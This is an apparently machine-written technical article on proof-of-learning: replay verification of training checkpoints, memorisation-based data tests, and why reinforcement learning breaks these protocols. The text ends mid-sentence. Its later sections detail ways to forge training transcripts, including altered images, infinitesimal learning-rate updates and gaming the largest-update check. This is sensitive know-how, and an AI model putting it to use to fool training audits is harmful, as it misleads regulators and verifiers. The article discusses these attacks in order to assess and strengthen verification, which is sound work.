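# Proof-of-Learning and Reinforcement Learning: Can a Training Transcript Certify or Rule Out On-Policy Training?

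## What a proof of training is and how reinforcement learning produces its data

A proof of training is a record that a developer uses to show an outside party how it trained a machine-learning model. The record contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings and code, the random seeds, and copies of the model saved at intervals. The outside party picks parts of the recorded computation, reruns them, and compares the results with the record.

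Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* for two uses. A company could settle a dispute over a stolen model by proving that it had done the training, and a company that farms out training to machines it does not trust could check the work that comes back. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to regulation, where governments would use such records to check that companies, or other governments, keep to agreed rules on large training runs. This is a harder problem because the cheat has done the training, holds the true record, and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost on producing a false one, whereas the cheat in an ownership dispute wants to avoid the cost of training. Even so, of the eight proposals for international agreements on AI that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch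 a GPU*, four include a cryptographic proof of training and three include rerunning declared workloads.

The prover trains the model and makes a claim about it, and the verifier checks the claim. The transcript is the training record, which Shavit writes as {M, D, W}, where M stands for the settings (including the random seed), D for the batches of data in order, and W for the saved copies of the weights, or checkpoints.

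Jia and colleagues designed their method for training runs that use a fixed dataset. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes much of its own training data during the run.

### A gradient step on a fixed batch

The weights of a neural network are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. Training changes them in small steps. At each step the training code takes a batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With the notation slightly changed, Jia and colleagues write the step as

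$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla_W \hat{L}(W_t, B_t)$$

Here $W_t$ is the weights before the step, $B_t$ is the batch, and $\nabla_W \hat{L}$ is the gradient of the average loss on that batch. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 2, and predicts w·x. Its training batch has one example, x = 1, whose correct answer is 3. If the loss is the squared error (wx − 3)², the gradient is 2·(2 − 3)·1 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2.2, and anyone who starts from the same weight, example and learning rate gets 2.2 too.

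A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. On real hardware, two runs of the same step give close but rarely identical results, so the verifier has to accept a small difference, called the tolerance. The checkpoint must also include the optimizer's internal state, as Shavit points out, because Adam and similar methods compute each step partly from earlier gradients.

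In this kind of training the dataset exists before the run. The code shuffles it and works through it batch by batch, and one full pass is an epoch. Because the weights don't affect what any batch contains, a developer could write down the whole sequence of batches, as a list of positions in the dataset, before computing the first gradient.

### Committing to data with a hash

Since the data exist early, the prover can commit to them early. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. If a prover publishes the hash of a dataset today and hands over the dataset next year, the verifier can hash what it receives and compare the two. If the hashes match, the prover has not swapped the data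 in between.

The published string reveals nothing useful about the data unless the file is so short or predictable that an outsider could guess its contents and test the guess. Adding random characters to the file before hashing removes that risk. For large datasets, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, suggest a Merkle tree, in which the prover hashes each item and then combines the hashes level by level, hashing again at each level, into one string. The prover can reveal only the items the verifier asks for, and the verifier can still check them against the published string.

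Jia and colleagues require signatures of the training batches when the prover keeps its data private. Without them, a dishonest prover could publish a series of checkpoints first and construct data to fit them afterwards. Shavit suggests an even earlier commitment, in which the chip's firmware logs a hash of the settings and batches at the start of training. The prover does not yet know which weights the run will pass through, so it cannot choose data that lead to a particular result.

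A commitment establishes that certain data existed by a certain date and have not changed since, but not whether the prover trained on them or who or what wrote them.

### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring attempts at them, and the model supplies the attempts. The model under training is called the policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution over what to output next. One sampled attempt, together with whatever came back from tools or the environment, is a rollout. The loop for language models, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, runs roughly like this:

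1. The training code picks a batch of prompts.
2. The current policy generates one or more rollouts for each prompt. In agent training it may call tools, run code or click through a program on the way.
3. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a trained model or a person.
4. The code converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than expected.
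5. The optimizer takes one or a few gradient steps that make rollouts with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.
6. The new weights go to the machines that generate text, and the loop starts again.

Many systems also penalise the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy, although Lambert notes that training for reasoning often omits this penalty.

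In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the policy wrote eight programs per prompt in Dafny, a language whose tools can check a proof that a program is correct. The reward came from running those tools, with partial credit for programs that built but did not verify. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average reward on held-out problems was 0.022, so almost nothing it wrote earned a meaningful score. Most of the better-scoring programs in later batches were presumably ones the starting model would seldom have produced.

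*VeriCUA* (2026) deals with agents that operate graphical programs. After each rollout, a trained judge model inspects the state of the environment, runs checks there, and returns success or failure as the reward. In such a system, the policy, the environment and the judge model together produce the batch that reaches the optimizer.

### The policy gradient, with a small example

The aim of the training is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. In Lambert's notation the gradient of that quantity is

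$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $a_t$ is the token or action at position $t$, $s_t$ is everything before it, and $A_t$ is the advantage. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and the advantage scales the step and sets its sign.

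The formula follows from writing the probability of a rollout as a product of the policy's probabilities for its own outputs and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. The developer therefore needs only sampled rollouts, not a model of the environment. But the average is over rollouts drawn from $p_\theta$, the distribution that the current weights produce. PPO and GRPO, the most widely used algorithms, keep this basic method and add limits on how far one batch can move the policy.

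In a minimal example, the only prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and the policy can answer only 56 or 54. The policy has a single weight θ and answers 56 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is one half at θ = 0. The sampler draws two answers and happens to get one of each.

- The rewards are 1 for 56 and 0 for 54. Their mean is ½, so the advantages are +½ and −½.
- For this policy, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = ½ for the answer 56 and −p = −½ for the answer 54.
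- Each product of advantage and gradient is ¼, so both answers push θ upwards. The average is ¼.
- With a learning rate of 1, θ moves from 0 to 0.25, and the probability of answering 56 rises from 50 to about 56 per cent.

Some algorithms compare each answer with the mean of the *other* answers instead. The advantages are then +1 and −1, and the step is twice as large.

If the sampler had drawn 56 twice, both rewards would have been 1, both advantages 0, and θ would not have changed. Two draws from an even policy agree half the time. So a single step can produce either of two models, one that answers correctly 56 per cent of the time and one that does so 50 per cent of the time, and each would sample its second batch from a different distribution. A run of thousands of steps branches like this at every step.

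The general formula also allows the code to use the raw reward as the weighting, without comparing it with the mean. In the example, the wrong answer would then contribute nothing, and the right answer would contribute exactly the gradient of an ordinary training step on the text "56". Taken alone, that reinforcement learning step has the same form as a step on a fixed dataset containing the correct answer, and the two differ in how the text got into the batch.

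### What depends on what

Two lines show how the two kinds of training differ. U is the gradient update, M is the settings and D is the dataset. In the second line, G is the whole process of sampling and scoring, x is the prompts, and z is everything random or external, such as sampling seeds and tool responses.

| | Where the batch comes from | The update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | $B_t$ = a chosen part of D | $W_{t+1} = U(W_t, B_t, M)$ |
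| Reinforcement learning | $B_t = G(W_t, x_t, z_t)$ | $W_{t+1} = U(W_t, B_t, M)$ |

The right-hand column is the same in both rows. Once the rollouts and their advantages are saved, a verifier can repeat a reinforcement learning update like any other gradient step. The difficulty is in the left-hand column, because the batch at step t depends on the weights at step t, which depend on every earlier batch. Even if fixing all the seeds in advance made the whole run predictable in principle, finding the contents of batch 5,000 would still require carrying out the 4,999 steps before it.

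A prover can thus commit beforehand to its prompts, scoring code and settings, but not to its rollouts. In an early proposal for commitments at the start of training, Shavit writes that "it is not obvious how to extend this approach" to online reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning because the data are not known in advance.

Training data is on-policy if the current version of the model generated it, and off-policy if it came from an older version or another source. Whether a sample is on-policy depends on the model's current weights, so a stored rollout that was on-policy when the model generated it becomes off-policy as training changes those weights.

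In practice, data can be on-policy to varying degrees. Lambert observes that the theory assumes exactly on-policy data, while working systems run slightly off-policy, partly because they commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch. In *RollVerify* (2026), the policy at step k generates the samples for an optimization step that produces the policy at step k+1. The system also carries unfinished rollouts forward for the new policy to complete, so one sample can contain segments from several versions of the model. The method cuts off segments that have become too off-policy and keeps the rest. The "verification" in its name refers to this internal check on staleness, not to an audit by an outsider.

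### Two claims to verify

A verifier may want to check either of two claims. The first is that a declared reinforcement learning run happened as described, meaning that the stated policy generated the rollouts, the stated scorer produced the rewards, and the recorded updates led to the final weights. The second is that no reinforcement learning happened, which covers everything that shaped the model, including anything outside the recorded run.

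Shavit's list of properties that a verifier might establish involves both claims. One property is the fraction of training steps that used reinforcement learning. A sample rule is that a model trained to write code by reinforcement learning, using more than some amount of computation, should not exceed a set score on chosen benchmarks. Enforcing that rule requires a trustworthy account of a declared run. A rule that permits no reinforcement learning requires the second claim. It also requires a definition of reinforcement learning, because some methods are borderline cases. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and Lambert classes it as off-policy by default.

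The second claim matters most to people who want to limit developers to non-agentic tools. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to superintelligent agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) would let a predictor use tools only if this does not train it to steer the world through its tool calls. The second claim would also be useful for agreements that restrict kinds of training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would require approval and monitoring for medium-sized training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limits on what models may learn from, which could be checked by re-running part of the chips' activity.

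## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Proof-of-learning, the replay method of Jia and colleagues, requires no change to the prover's training except more logging. Choi and colleagues later added faster tests and extended the method to provers who want to hide which data they used.

### What the prover logs

The log has four parts:

- the weights, which the prover saves once every k steps;
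- the positions in the dataset of the examples in each batch;
- a signature, such as a hash, of the data in each batch;
- whatever else a second person would need to repeat the steps, such as the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer and the learning rate at each step.

The checkpointing interval is k. A run of E epochs with S steps each leaves ES/k checkpoints. Each checkpoint is as large as the model, so the weights take up most of the space. Jia and colleagues halved this space by saving each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Storing only hashes would take almost no space, but hardware noise would give even an honest replay a different hash.

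When the run ends, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. Because of the timestamp, a rival who copies the log later cannot claim to have had it first. The verifier can wait to check the log until someone disputes the prover's claim. If the dataset is private, the prover then hands over only the batches the verifier asks for, and the verifier compares them with the signatures.

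### Replaying a segment

Verification goes as follows:

1. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from.
2. It measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next.
3. In each epoch, it picks the Q pairs of checkpoints that lie furthest apart.
4. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint $W_t$, runs the k recorded steps on the recorded batches and arrives at its own weights $W'_{t+k}$.
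5. It accepts the segment if $d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$, where d is a measure of distance, for instance the ordinary Euclidean one, and δ is the tolerance.

A single failure is enough to reject the log.

The verifier works in short segments because small errors accumulate. Jia and colleagues write a real training step with an extra term:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla_W \hat{L}(W_t, B_t) + z_t$$

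Here $z_t$ is noise from the chips and low-level software. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, the entropy of the run (a measure of how many different paths it could take) grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Two runs with the same starting weights and batches therefore drift apart. A verifier who starts each replay from a recorded checkpoint avoids the drift that built up before that checkpoint.

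Jia and colleagues measured the drift on two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which has 10 image classes, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Each dataset has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, and each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. To put the errors on a common scale, they divided them by $d_{\text{ref}}$, the average distance between two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights and batch orders. An error near 1 means that the replay ended about as far from the record as an independently trained model would.

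| Largest replay error, as a share of $d_{\text{ref}}$ (Euclidean distance) | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying one step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Replaying the whole run from the start | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Replaying the whole run with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

So a verifier who reran an honest run in full could not tell the result from somebody else's model, but one who repeated single steps would match the recorded results almost exactly. Deterministic operations, which are library settings that remove some of the randomness, helped with the smaller network but not the larger one. Jia and colleagues report that these settings slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

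### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than any error that an honest replay produces and smaller than $d_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_t \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t)$ is the replay error of the segment that starts at step t. With one-step errors around a thousandth of $d_{\text{ref}}$, this leaves a wide range to choose from. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, a shorter account of the method, put δ two orders of magnitude below $d_{\text{ref}}$. The original paper also suggests the average size of a few gradient updates.

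The verifier must calibrate δ before it starts, because the right tolerance depends on the hardware, architecture, dataset, learning rate and checkpointing interval. Longer segments accumulate more noise and need a looser tolerance. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed well below that of a full rerun even with one checkpoint per epoch. The learning rate made a marked difference only when it was set to 1, where training becomes unstable.

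Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include all seven designers of the method, point out in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that using a single δ for the whole run assumes the same noise at every step. Where the true noise is smaller than δ, a dishonest prover can submit false updates that stay within the tolerance. They prove that each step has a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest updates, but nobody knows how to calculate it because the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software.

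As a stopgap they scale the tolerance to the update. If g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ the replayed one, the verifier accepts when

$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \, \min\{\|g\|, \|g'\|\}$$

With α = 1, the difference is the shortest side of the triangle that g and g′ form, so the angle between the two updates is at most 60 degrees. A fixed δ doesn't limit the angle, and if the update is small enough, a replay that moved the weights in the opposite direction would pass. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the scaled tolerance stopped every attack known at the time, but they have no proof that it would stop new ones.

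### Why the verifier checks the largest updates

A verifier who replays Q segments of k steps from each epoch of S steps repeats a fraction Qk/S of the training. In the CIFAR runs, with Q = k = 1, that is 200 of 78,000 steps, or about 0.26%. Saving only one checkpoint per epoch would cut storage by a factor of 390, but each epoch would then be a single segment, so the verifier would have to repeat the entire run.

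Even the version that needs less compute exposes a good deal of the data to the verifier. The original paper gives the expected share of the dataset that the verifier sees as $1 - (1 - Qk/S)^E$. For the CIFAR runs with Q = k = 1, this is about 40 per cent, because the images are reshuffled each epoch and the verifier sees a different batch every time.

Jia and colleagues choose the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, since developers pick learning rates that avoid overshooting, and because a forged log often contains a jump. For example, a thief who has a model's final weights can fine-tune them for one epoch to get a genuine record of the end of a run, then briefly train a fresh model to get a genuine record of a beginning. When he joins the two records, the only false step in the combined log is the jump between them.

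Jia and colleagues made logs like this. The jump at the join was about as large as $d_{\text{ref}}$ and far larger than any genuine update, so a verifier who checked the largest update in each epoch would find it. A verifier who checked the same number of steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

The original paper concedes that a cheat who knows Q can exploit this rule by making Q genuine updates with a huge learning rate in each epoch, so that the verifier uses all its checks on those. Checking some further segments at random would help, as would testing the model's accuracy at intervals, since the huge updates would probably lower it. Fang and colleagues argue more generally that checking a subset is as good as checking everything only if the subset is sure to contain an invalid update whenever the log does, and that an update's size alone gives no reason to expect this.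 How to choose a subset with that property is an open question.

### Checking the starting weights

Replay shows how the prover got from one checkpoint to the next, which is of little use if the first checkpoint was already fully trained. A thief could train stolen weights for a few more steps, log those steps honestly and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization.

To prevent this, the verifier applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether a set of numbers plausibly came from a stated distribution. The prover names the distribution it drew its initial weights from, and the verifier tests each layer of the network against it, rejecting the log if any layer fails. With a significance level of 0.01, the test rejected ResNet-20 after seven training steps on average and ResNet-50 after one, when both models were still barely better than guessing. Choi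 and colleagues note that a prover can still pick a convenient starting point that looks random enough to pass.

When a training run starts from an existing model, as many do, Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for that model and for each model before it, back to a random initialization. An honest prover's chance of passing the whole chain is the product of its chances of passing each proof. If each proof had a 95 per cent chance of passing, a chain of three would pass 86 per cent of the time.

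Reinforcement learning of a language model normally starts from a pretrained network, so the statistical test cannot help with that stage. The verifier also needs a proof of the pretraining.

### From proving work to proving data

Proof-of-learning is meant to show that somebody did the training. A regulator may care more about the training data, for example whether a developer trained on hacking manuals it didn't declare. Choi and colleagues call this problem proof-of-training-data and define it with two requirements. The true run used dataset $D^*$ and settings $M^*$, and it produced the final weights $W^*$ and supporting evidence $J^*$, which in practice is the checkpoints. The verifier's procedure V returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject.

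For an honest prover,

$$\Pr[V(D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*) = 1] \ge 1 - \delta_1$$

For any adversary with a feasible amount of computing power who constructs a false account (D, M, J) of the same weights, with $D \ne D^*$,

$$\Pr[V(D, M, J, W^*) = 0] \ge 1 - \delta_2$$

Both error rates, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, must be far below one half. The probabilities are over the hardware noise and the random choices of the verifier and the adversary.

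This adversary is the developer in Shavit's regulatory setting, who holds the true record and may use more compute than the original run did. For proof-of-learning, Jia and colleagues assume a weaker adversary, a thief who has the final weights and the dataset but not the intermediate checkpoints or the random seeds. Their protocol only has to make cheating take as much compute as training. A protocol that met the stricter definition would therefore also settle ownership disputes.

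Choi and colleagues split the task into two conditions. *Faithfulness* means that the verifier can detect a series of checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced. *Uniqueness* means that the prover cannot find a second dataset and settings that would lead to the same final weights through a valid run. Replay tests only faithfulness. If a prover found such a dataset and declared it instead of the real one, every segment would replay correctly even though the declaration was false. They address uniqueness by tying the starting weights and the order of the data to a hash of the dataset.

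The tools do not provably meet the definition. The definition also forbids any difference between $D$ and $D^*$, even a single example, and a verifier who uses much less compute than the training run will almost certainly miss a change to a handful of examples. The tests are meant to detect deviations that affect a substantial fraction of the data.

Their replay test measures the error differently from the original one. With $\hat{W}_i$ as the replayed checkpoint, $W_i$ as the recorded one and $W_{i-1}$ as the checkpoint from which both started, the normalised reproduction error is

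$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

The denominator is the average of the distances the weights moved in the recorded and replayed segments. If a segment moves the weights by 10 units and the replay ends 0.2 units from the record, the error is about 0.02. If the segment moves them by only half a unit, the same gap gives an error of about 0.4. The measure is therefore stricter where training moves the weights slowly, unlike a fixed share of $d_{\text{ref}}$.

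### Testing checkpoints by what the model remembers

Replay is too expensive to apply to every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that needs no training. They found one in the tendency of models to fit the examples they have just seen slightly better than other examples. For a training example d and weights W, they define memorisation as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}[\mathcal{L}(d', W)] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

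where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a validation set, that is, examples that the prover held out of training. The value is positive when the model does better on d than on the average unseen example. The memorisation delta is the change from one checkpoint to the next:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

If the prover really trained on d between checkpoints i − 1 and i, the delta should usually be high. To check the declared order of the data, the verifier can take the median delta over randomly chosen training examples and count how many examples from the declared segment have a higher delta. If the declared order were false, about half would, and the chance of 65 or more out of 100 would be about 0.2%.

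The same quantity gives a limit on how much data the prover secretly left out. Let F(X) be the share of examples in a set X whose delta falls in the lowest tenth of the values for the validation set. For the validation set itself, F is about 0.1 by construction. For examples on which the model did train, it should be much lower. If the prover skipped a fraction κ of segment $\Pi_i$, the skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so

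$$F(\Pi_i) = (1 - \kappa)\,F(\text{trained part}) + \kappa\,F(D_v) \ \ge\ \kappa\,F(D_v)$$

Dividing by $F(D_v)$ gives the bound:

$$\kappa \le \lambda = \frac{F(\Pi_i)}{F(D_v)}$$

If 3 per cent of the declared examples fall in the lowest tenth, λ is 0.3, and the prover left out at most 30 per cent of the segment. A high λ gives the verifier a reason to replay the segment, but it does not prove that anything is missing. The bound also depends on the skipped examples resembling the validation set, so it might be misleading if the prover left out only unusual ones.

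### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers released the exact order of the training data.

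In both families, average memorisation of a segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded slowly. The effect was clearer in larger models. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia it became faint towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low, while in the largest it remained visible to the last few checkpoints. Sampling 1 per cent of the data was usually enough to see the effect, and sometimes 0.1 per cent was enough.

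The bound on omitted data, λ, also worked better in the bigger models. An honest run of the largest Pythia model gave a λ of about 0.05 with checkpoints up to 5,000 steps apart, while the smallest model gave no useful bound. The researchers also trained GPT-2 with 0, 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment missing and calculated λ from 1 per cent of the data, over 20 random seeds. λ was low for the complete segment and consistently higher even when only 5 per cent was missing.

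Memorisation tests cannot reveal data that the prover *added*, because the verifier does not know which examples to test, so it needs to replay parts of the run. Choi and colleagues added extra text to single segments of GPT-2 training, either 50 per cent more from the same source or 5 per cent more from GitHub. Both additions left the replayed weights visibly further from the recorded ones than in honest replays. They also made the weights move further in the affected segment than in its neighbours, so a verifier can use the size of the movement to decide which segments to check. Neither method would catch a modest amount of extra data in only a few segments. Undeclared reinforcement learning updates in the middle of a declared run would be an addition of this kind, and whether a verifier caught them would depend on which segments it replayed.

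In the full procedure, the verifier samples each segment and marks it for replay if the bound on omitted data is too high, if the validation loss jumps, or if the weights moved an unusual distance. It also picks some segments to replay at random, because if a prover adds data to every segment, no segment will stand out.

Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests use as little as 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. The verifier calculates losses on four samples of 1 per cent each, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as calculating a gradient, so the total is 4 × 0.01 ÷ 3. This excludes replay, which adds another 5.6 per cent for each segment replayed in a run with 18 segments, such as the GPT-2 run.

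### What both protocols take for granted

Neither team tested its protocol on reinforcement learning. The first item below is Choi and colleagues' reason for excluding it, and the other three are inferences from the form of the policy gradient.

- **The data exist independently of the weights.** Both protocols treat a batch as a selection from a dataset, and the hash that ties down the order of the data requires the whole dataset before the first step. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption, because the policy at each step writes the batch on which it then trains.
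- **Updates are large compared with hardware noise.** If a segment moves the weights by less than the tolerance, the distance test cannot distinguish a prover who did the training from one who left the weights alone. Reinforcement learning can break this assumption, because when the code compares each rollout with the average for its prompt, prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward contribute nothing to the update.
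- **Training lowers the loss on each training point.** Only the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues need this, and replay works without it. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption, because a rollout with a negative advantage becomes less likely and its loss goes up.
- **The verifier may see everything.** It needs the weights, the code and the data it tests, as well as hardware that can repeat the steps, and both teams leave confidentiality largely to later work. Reinforcement learning does not break this assumption, but it adds the rollouts, the scorer and the environment's responses to what the prover must disclose.

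## Forged transcripts and data chosen by the prover

Researchers call a false transcript that passes verification a spoof. Jia and colleagues, whose cheat is a thief with stolen weights who wants to avoid the cost of training, distinguished four kinds:

- A *retraining-based* spoof reproduces the owner's own transcript, step for step.
- A *stochastic* spoof is a different transcript that ends at the same weights and contains only genuine updates.
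- A *structurally correct* spoof also ends at the same weights, but honest training could not have produced at least one of its updates, and the verifier fails to notice.
- A *distillation-based* spoof is a genuine transcript for a different model that behaves like the stolen one.

A developer with something to hide from a regulator already has the true transcript, so it doesn't need the first kind. A stochastic spoof would serve it best, because every replay would succeed even though the declared data were false. The developer could also use the distillation-based kind by training one model with reinforcement learning, training a second on the first one's outputs, and handing over a genuine transcript for the second.

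### Altered images for invented checkpoints

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented a working spoof in the same year as the original protocol. The thief invents the checkpoints first, then makes data to account for them. The technique comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly to make a classifier mislabel them. An attacker finds the alterations by gradient descent on the pixels while the model's weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues adjust pixels in much the same way, but to control how a training step on the image changes the weights.

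In their first version, the thief briefly trains a fresh model and then alters one batch so that a single step on it jumps to the stolen weights. This worked badly. On CIFAR-10, a forgery that took as long as honest training had a replay error of 0.28, compared with 0.03 for the honest record. Both errors are fractions of $d_{\text{ref}}$, the usual distance between independently trained models. Fang and colleagues explain that altering images can produce only a tiny part of the updates the thief might need, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000 components.

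The second version doesn't try to steer the weights anywhere. The thief draws starting weights from the declared distribution and arranges them in the same order of size as the stolen weights. They pass the statistical test, which ignores which weight has which value, and they lie fairly close to the stolen model. The thief then spaces invented checkpoints along the line between the two, each closer to the next than the tolerance δ. Finally he looks for small changes R to the images X that make the gradient almost vanish, by minimising

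$$\|\nabla_W \hat{L}(W, X + R)\| + \|R\|$$

When a verifier replays a segment on the altered images, the weights barely change. The next recorded checkpoint is less than δ from the replayed result, so the segment passes. A third version of the attack alters all the batches of a segment together to save time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on the two CIFAR models from the original paper and on a ResNet-18 that they trained on 13,000 photographs from 10 classes of ImageNet. The forged record can be much shorter than the true one:

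| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the honest run | 78,000 | 78,000 | 20,200 |
| Forged steps for a successful spoof, second version | 1,000–4,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 500–3,000 |
| Forged steps for a successful spoof, third version | 1,000–6,000 | 1,500–4,000 | 500–18,000 |

Below these ranges, the forgery's replay error was larger than an honest run's on at least one distance measure, and above them the forgery took longer than the training.

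The attack also worked when the thief used a half of CIFAR-10 that the owner had not trained on, so a verifier cannot rely on spotting altered copies of the owner's images. Testing the checkpoints' accuracy would not help much either, because the thief can add noise to the forged checkpoints so that their accuracy rises over the run as it would in normal training.

Zhang and colleagues call their forgeries stochastic spoofs. Fang and colleagues class them as structurally correct, which fits the definitions better, since training on the altered images does not lead to the recorded checkpoints. They also found that the attack depends on long segments and a loose tolerance. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of a tenth of $d_{\text{ref}}$. When Fang and colleagues cut both by a factor of ten, the search for suitable alterations failed. A verifier who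 sets the checkpointing interval itself can therefore block this attack.

The two teams also disagree about how much computation the alterations take. Zhang and colleagues count each round as three gradient computations. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and found that one part of a round, computing the second derivative, took more than 20 times as long as computing an ordinary gradient.

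### Cheaper spoofs that need no particular data

Fang and colleagues showed that the thief does not need altered images. In their infinitesimal update attack, he again invents closely spaced checkpoints, but declares a learning rate so small that no batch could move the weights noticeably, so the data can be random. They tested the attack on both CIFAR models against a verifier who replayed every update with a tolerance of 0.008 of $d_{\text{ref}}$, and the replay errors stayed far below that tolerance. Inventing a checkpoint takes at most as much computation as one forward pass (running the model on an example without learning from it), whereas an honest gradient step takes about as much as three. They estimate that their attack is more than 40 times faster than the one by Zhang and colleagues.

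Their second attack exploits the rule that the verifier checks the largest updates. The thief makes five genuine updates per epoch with a large learning rate and invents the rest. A verifier who checked the five largest updates in each epoch picked the genuine ones every time.

Fang and colleagues propose to counter the first attack with the tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update. This rule did not reject slow, honest training in their test, where a model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs.

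Both attacks rely on false updates that the verifier overlooks. Fang and colleagues also looked for a stochastic spoof, where there would be nothing to overlook. Such a spoof would destroy the owner's claim to precedence, that is, to having trained the model first. They tried four routes:

- **Training again and hoping for the same result.** ResNet-20 models with the same training data but different random seeds ended about 71 units apart, while the weights of such a model, taken as one long vector, have a length of only about 55. A thief has no realistic chance of reaching the owner's weights without aiming for them.
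- **Reordering the data.** They took a thief's model, calculated the update from each training image in turn and asked whether it would bring the model closer to the stolen weights. None did, either at the start or after 200 epochs of training. Since the gradient of a batch is the average over its images, this leaves little hope of finding a useful order.
- **Making synthetic data.** They alternated between ordinary training and adjusting the data to pull the model towards the stolen weights. Progress on one goal tended to undo progress on the other.
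- **Changing the optimizer.** Here they let the thief combine updates with whatever coefficients brought him closest to the target. The distance fell steadily but was still large when he had spent as much as honest training costs.

They conclude that cheap stochastic spoofs for deep networks probably do not exist yet, and that new optimizers could change this.

### Why there is no proof of security

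A formal proof would require answers to three open questions about deep learning. Two are about verification: how large the noise is at each step, and which updates a verifier must check to be sure of catching a false one. The third is whether someone who knows the final weights needs less computation to find a valid sequence of updates that leads to them.

Simple models often have a convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Everyone who trains such a model to convergence on the same data arrives at the same weights, so a thief can produce a genuine transcript just by training. The loss of a deep network has many low points and many routes to each. A thief knows which low point the owner reached, but theorists don't know whether this gives him a shortcut.

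Fang and colleagues state the problem as follows. Let E be the average cost of honest training, and let F be a method that takes the dataset D and the final weights $W_T$ and returns a valid transcript. F is *c-cheap* if its own average cost satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[C(F(D, W_T))] < cE, \qquad 0 \le c < 1$$

Proof-of-learning establishes precedence only if no such method exists for any c below 1. They could not prove that, but they did derive conditions that a cheap method would have to meet. One result concerns a prover who simply draws honest transcripts at random until a cheap one turns up. To have a two-in-three chance of success, this prover needs at least

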